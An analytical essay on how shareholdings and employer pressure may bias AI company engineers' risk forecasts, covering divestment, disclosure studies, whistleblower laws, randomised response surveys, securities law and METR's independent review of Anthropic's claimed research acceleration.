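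A record on the same subject deserves more weight. In Tetlock's long-range study, accuracy held up better over time on nuclear weapons, where specialists had an edge in the shorter forecasts. An engineer who has predicted AI capabilities well for several years is therefore worth asking about the next few, and perhaps about the early indicators of a longer-term risk. But someone can predict test scores well without knowing whether governments will respond to a dangerous system or whether that system will kill anyone.

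The regulator can at least check whether an engineer's long-range forecasts are consistent. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52%. An engineer who puts the risk at 1% a year now but only 5% by 2100 must expect the annual risk to fall sharply, and the regulator can ask her why. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the nuclear specialists' answers followed this arithmetic more closely than other people's. The check can expose muddled thinking, but a careful liar can pass it by lowering every figure consistently.

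Even a long record of accurate forecasts may reflect luck. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average squared error of 0.85 against 0.73. For the 100 years to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%, so a government choosing between them in 2022 would have had much the same forecast whichever group it trusted.

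## What can be done about the stakes themselves?

A payment for accuracy mostly can't compete with the engineer's shares on a question about 2050. Her employer or the regulator could instead change what she owns, disclose it to the people who use her forecast, or protect her if she says something unwelcome. They could also show the company's evidence to someone who owns no shares.

### Paying risk assessors in cash

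An AI company could start by paying only cash to the staff who assess whether its models are safe. Suppose each of them earns $850,000 a year, two thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares with cash would cost about $17 million a year for a team of 30, but about $3 billion for a workforce of 5,300, so the measure is practical only for a small group.

Anthropic already applies this principle to outsiders. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic's own risk reports, however, come from a workforce it pays partly in shares.

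The main objection to paying in cash instead of equity is that good people would refuse the job. Someone who had insisted on cash in Anthropic's early years would have missed nearly all of the rise in its share price. The company could offer a higher salary, but a bonus that tracked the share price would recreate the stake. Talented researchers might work on making models more capable instead, and those who accepted cash might be unusually rich or unusually worried about AI.

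Paying the assessor in cash also leaves her dependent on her employer. If her report delays a model, she may not lose a fortune, but she can still lose her salary.

### Selling shares or stepping aside

A stricter rule makes it a crime for US federal officials to work on a government matter that affects their own financial interests, with exceptions for small holdings, such as up to $15,000 in the shares of listed companies. An official who has to sell holdings can postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting in government bonds or diversified funds. A similar tax break could make it easier for an AI engineer to sell shares before joining a regulator's panel.

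Selling shares can remove most of an expert's incentive to misreport. In the earlier hedging example, the engineer would have $4 million if the event happened and $1 million if it didn't, so she reported 20% when she believed the probability was 50%. If the shares account for the whole difference and she sells 87% of them at a price halfway between their two values, she will have $2.7 million if the event happens and $2.3 million if it doesn't, and she will report 46%. In the cyberattack example, selling 99% of her shares would cut the cost of a restriction to her from $200,000 to $2,000. The b needed for her to report honestly when she believed the probability was 30% would fall from $20 million to $200,000.

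Anthropic's staff can sell no more than 45% of their stock until some time after the company's 2026 results. Many listed companies also forbid employees to hedge their shares by betting that the price will fall.

If an engineer sells her shares in her employer, what she buys with the money also matters. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) studied the experts who advise the US drug regulator. Those with financial ties only to the company behind a drug had about a 63% chance of voting in its favour, compared with 52% for those with no ties. Experts who also had ties to competitors showed no such bias. But approving a drug often hurts rival companies, while requiring a licence for large training runs could hurt every AI developer. An engineer who swapped her shares for a fund of AI companies would have less reason to favour her employer,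 but would still lose money if regulation hurt the whole industry.

Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular decision, doesn't require an expert to sell anything. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings. Excluding the members with conflicts would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it wouldn't have changed any meeting's outcome. A few shareholders are similarly unlikely to shift a panel's median forecast very far. But if most people who understand the evidence own shares, recusal would leave the panel with little expertise.

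A compromise is to let the engineer explain the test results and answer questions, then leave before the panel makes its forecast. She could still choose which results to emphasise, but the panel could question her about the rest.

### Loyalty, charity and former staff

An engineer who sells her shares in an AI company will still have friends who work there. Spending every day with people who share a view of AI may influence her forecasts more than her wealth does, but nobody has measured the two effects separately among AI company staff. If the social influence is stronger, divestment would remove only the smaller source of bias.

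Pledging shares to charity solves even less. On the figures given earlier, the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders are worth about $111 billion. An employee who cares about the causes they plan to support has a reason to want a high share price. Giving up her own shares would remove her personal financial reason but would hardly change this one.

Asking people who still own shares also has an advantage. When an engineer calls for a restriction that would cost her $200,000, her colleagues have good reason to think she means it. Her warning would be less striking if she had sold her shares first, because she would have less money to lose.

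Former staff no longer have to please a manager, but they often keep their shares, and what they know goes out of date quickly. They may also have left because they were more worried than their colleagues, or because of a quarrel. A regulator should ask when they left and what they still own, and not treat them as neutral just because they have left.

### Does disclosing the stake help?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accuracy. Each got advice from another student who had looked at the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

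| What the adviser's pay depended on | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, which the guesser didn't know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, which the guesser did know | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the guessers knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by an extra $2.67 on average. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the guesses ended up $1.33 higher than with no disclosure. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. An engineer who declares her shares to the regulator might exaggerate for the same reasons.

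The same researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but other experiments have had different results. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found little effect in either direction. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many avoided it when they would have to disclose it, so requiring disclosure improved their advice. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could also make advice less biased where the profession expected advisers to put the client first, as in medicine.

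Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but were more likely to follow their advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

The regulator should therefore collect shareholdings separately from the forecasts, and from somebody other than the engineer. It can then use them to choose the panel and to check whether people with more stock give different answers. A note at the end of her forecast that she owns shares is much less useful, because the reader can't tell how much to adjust the forecast.

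### When speaking could cost an employee her shares

OpenAI's exit agreements gave its staff a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign. He estimated that his equity, worth about $1.7 million, made up roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

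After the reports, OpenAI said that it wouldn't take back anyone's vested equity and released former staff from most of these promises. According to OnLabor, nine current and former employees then publicly criticised the company in June for "recklessly racing" to build AGI. Through an open letter, they asked AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

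Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI takes over AI research. Mowshowitz judges that the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of that timeline. The forecast is an example of what the public can lose when a company buys former insiders' silence, though one forecast doesn't prove that former insiders are accurate in general.

### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with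 the power to investigate. The largest developers must also set up a channel for anonymous internal reports.

The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. It also doesn't clearly protect an ordinary forecast. If a covered employee tells a regulator that AI has a 40% chance of automating most AI research within two years, she hasn't necessarily reported a specific danger. She would more likely be protected if she reported that a particular model had helped someone build a weapon in a test.

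SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 2% of an average Anthropic employee's holding.

Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Companies also may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the agency about OpenAI's agreements. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend federal protection to people who report substantial dangers from AI, even if the company had broken no law.

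All these laws offer a remedy after an employer has retaliated. A court may eventually give the engineer her job back, but it can't make the few other companies in the field want to hire her.

### Anonymous answers

If nobody can link the engineer to her forecast, her employer can't punish her for it. Leaving names off the form may not be enough, because a company can often work out who in a small group wrote what. In the survey of 16 Anthropic staff described earlier, the company was able to go back to the five whose answers implied more risk.

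Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, gives each person a credible excuse for her answer. Suppose a regulator asks 200 engineers whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

1. Each engineer rolls a die in private. If it shows 1, she writes "yes", and if it shows 6, she writes "no", whatever she believes. Otherwise she answers honestly.
2. Suppose 40% of the answers are "yes". The die should have produced about 16.7 of those percentage points, which leaves 23.3.
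3. The remaining "yes" answers come from the two thirds of engineers who answered honestly. The estimated share who believe the chance is above 10% is therefore 23.3/66.7, or 35%.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The 95% range runs from about 25% to 45%, compared with 28% to 42% if all 200 had answered a direct question honestly. The privacy is also incomplete. An employer who saw a "yes" could infer a 73% chance that the engineer meant it, up from 35% for a random colleague. The regulator could force more of the answers to increase privacy, but would then need more engineers to get the same precision.

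The method also does nothing about a stake in the decision. Suppose half of the engineers who believe the chance is above 10% want to avoid regulation, so they write "no" whatever the die shows. The estimate then falls to about 13%. If the same people had lied in an ordinary survey, the estimate would have been higher, at 17.5%, because without the die there are no extra "yes" answers for them to suppress.

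Trials of randomised response have had mixed results. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, compared survey answers about an abortion referendum in Mississippi with the actual votes, and found that randomised response came closer to them than direct questions. But *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that the method sometimes produced fewer admissions than direct questions, partly because people feared that others would mistake a forced "yes" for a real one.

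Anonymity also reduces accountability. The regulator can't track an anonymous engineer's accuracy, correct for her past errors, ask what evidence she has, or find out how many shares she owns. She also risks no embarrassment if she is careless or dishonest. An outside body could solve part of this by giving each engineer a permanent code, keeping the list of names secret, and recording her forecasts and shareholdings under the code. The engineers would then have to trust that body to resist pressure from their employer.

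### What securities law requires

Investors can sue a listed company for misleading them, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it says in public. The law is strictest about a company's first sale of shares. If the registration papers contain a materially false statement or a misleading omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

Forecasts and opinions are harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Suppose a company writes that it "believes" its models haven't doubled the pace of research, but doesn't mention that its own measurements suggest they have. Investors could argue that the sentence misled them even if the executives believed it.

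Once a company is listed, a 1995 law gives it a safe harbour from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if it labels them as predictions and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Several courts have read this protection as applying even when the company knew the prediction was false. If the warnings are missing or too vague, investors still have to prove that the company knew the prediction was false. The SEC can bring its own case regardless of the safe harbour.

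The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, so it wouldn't protect the forecast in Anthropic's amended prospectus that led the company to declare that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It also doesn't cover claims about the present, such as "AI has not yet doubled our pace".

These rules discourage outright lies more than they encourage useful forecasts. A company's lawyers will usually prefer a paragraph of general warnings to a 40% probability, because the number gives a future plaintiff a specific claim to attack. They may also advise against surveying the engineers, since a lawsuit could force the company to hand over the answers. Investors can sue only over statements that misled them. An engineer who knowingly lies to a federal agency may be committing a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that she believed 40% when she wrote 10%.

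### An outsider checks the company's figure

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 allows an unusually direct comparison between a developer's judgement and that of outsiders who saw much of the same evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

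| Source | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2, plausibly more |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's own assessment, October | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |

According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the figure as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial next to the uncertainty in either figure. In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

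Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was twice as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic also said in the public report that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

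The company's private estimate was close to the outsiders', so this case shows little sign that owning shares had given its staff a very different belief. The larger gap was between what the company wrote privately and what it told the public. But this is one case, and METR relied on Anthropic's data and staff, so both could have made the same mistakes.

People without access had been further off. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On this question, lacking the evidence seems to have caused a bigger error than financial stakes did.

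Brinsa reports that even with access, METR's team wasn't unanimous about the doubling. Anthropic's staff also had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A regulator who asked engineers how much AI speeds them up, and took the answer as the speedup of the whole company, would have been wrong by a factor of six.

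An earlier review shows why it helps to let evaluators look beyond the company's own report. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February risk report's reassuring conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the report.

### Who controls what the evaluators publish

METR's access terms became more generous during the autumn of 2026. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using a questionnaire, one interview, scores on 212 benchmarks and ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

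For the study of acceleration, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered. They mattered a great deal, because they covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

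Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. That is plausible, and Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions. But readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgement, since evaluators have no settled methods to apply. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

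On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can still require certain redactions.

### What the evaluators depend on

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. But Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

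Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who, unlike METR, get their powers from the law.

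METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence against the charge that METR can't be frank, but it can't show whether METR would be equally frank about a finding that threatened a major product, when losing access would hurt it more.

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who hires and pays evaluators can make them report much more accurately. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually were. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this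 group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

A government could copy much of this for AI by giving evaluators a legal right of access, paying them from a levy on developers and choosing which evaluator goes to which company. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Anyone can test the air from the same chimney again, but a second evaluator who saw all of Anthropic's evidence might reasonably arrive at 1.4 when the first got 2. Few people have the skill to do the work, and many of them have friends at the companies or may want to work there later.
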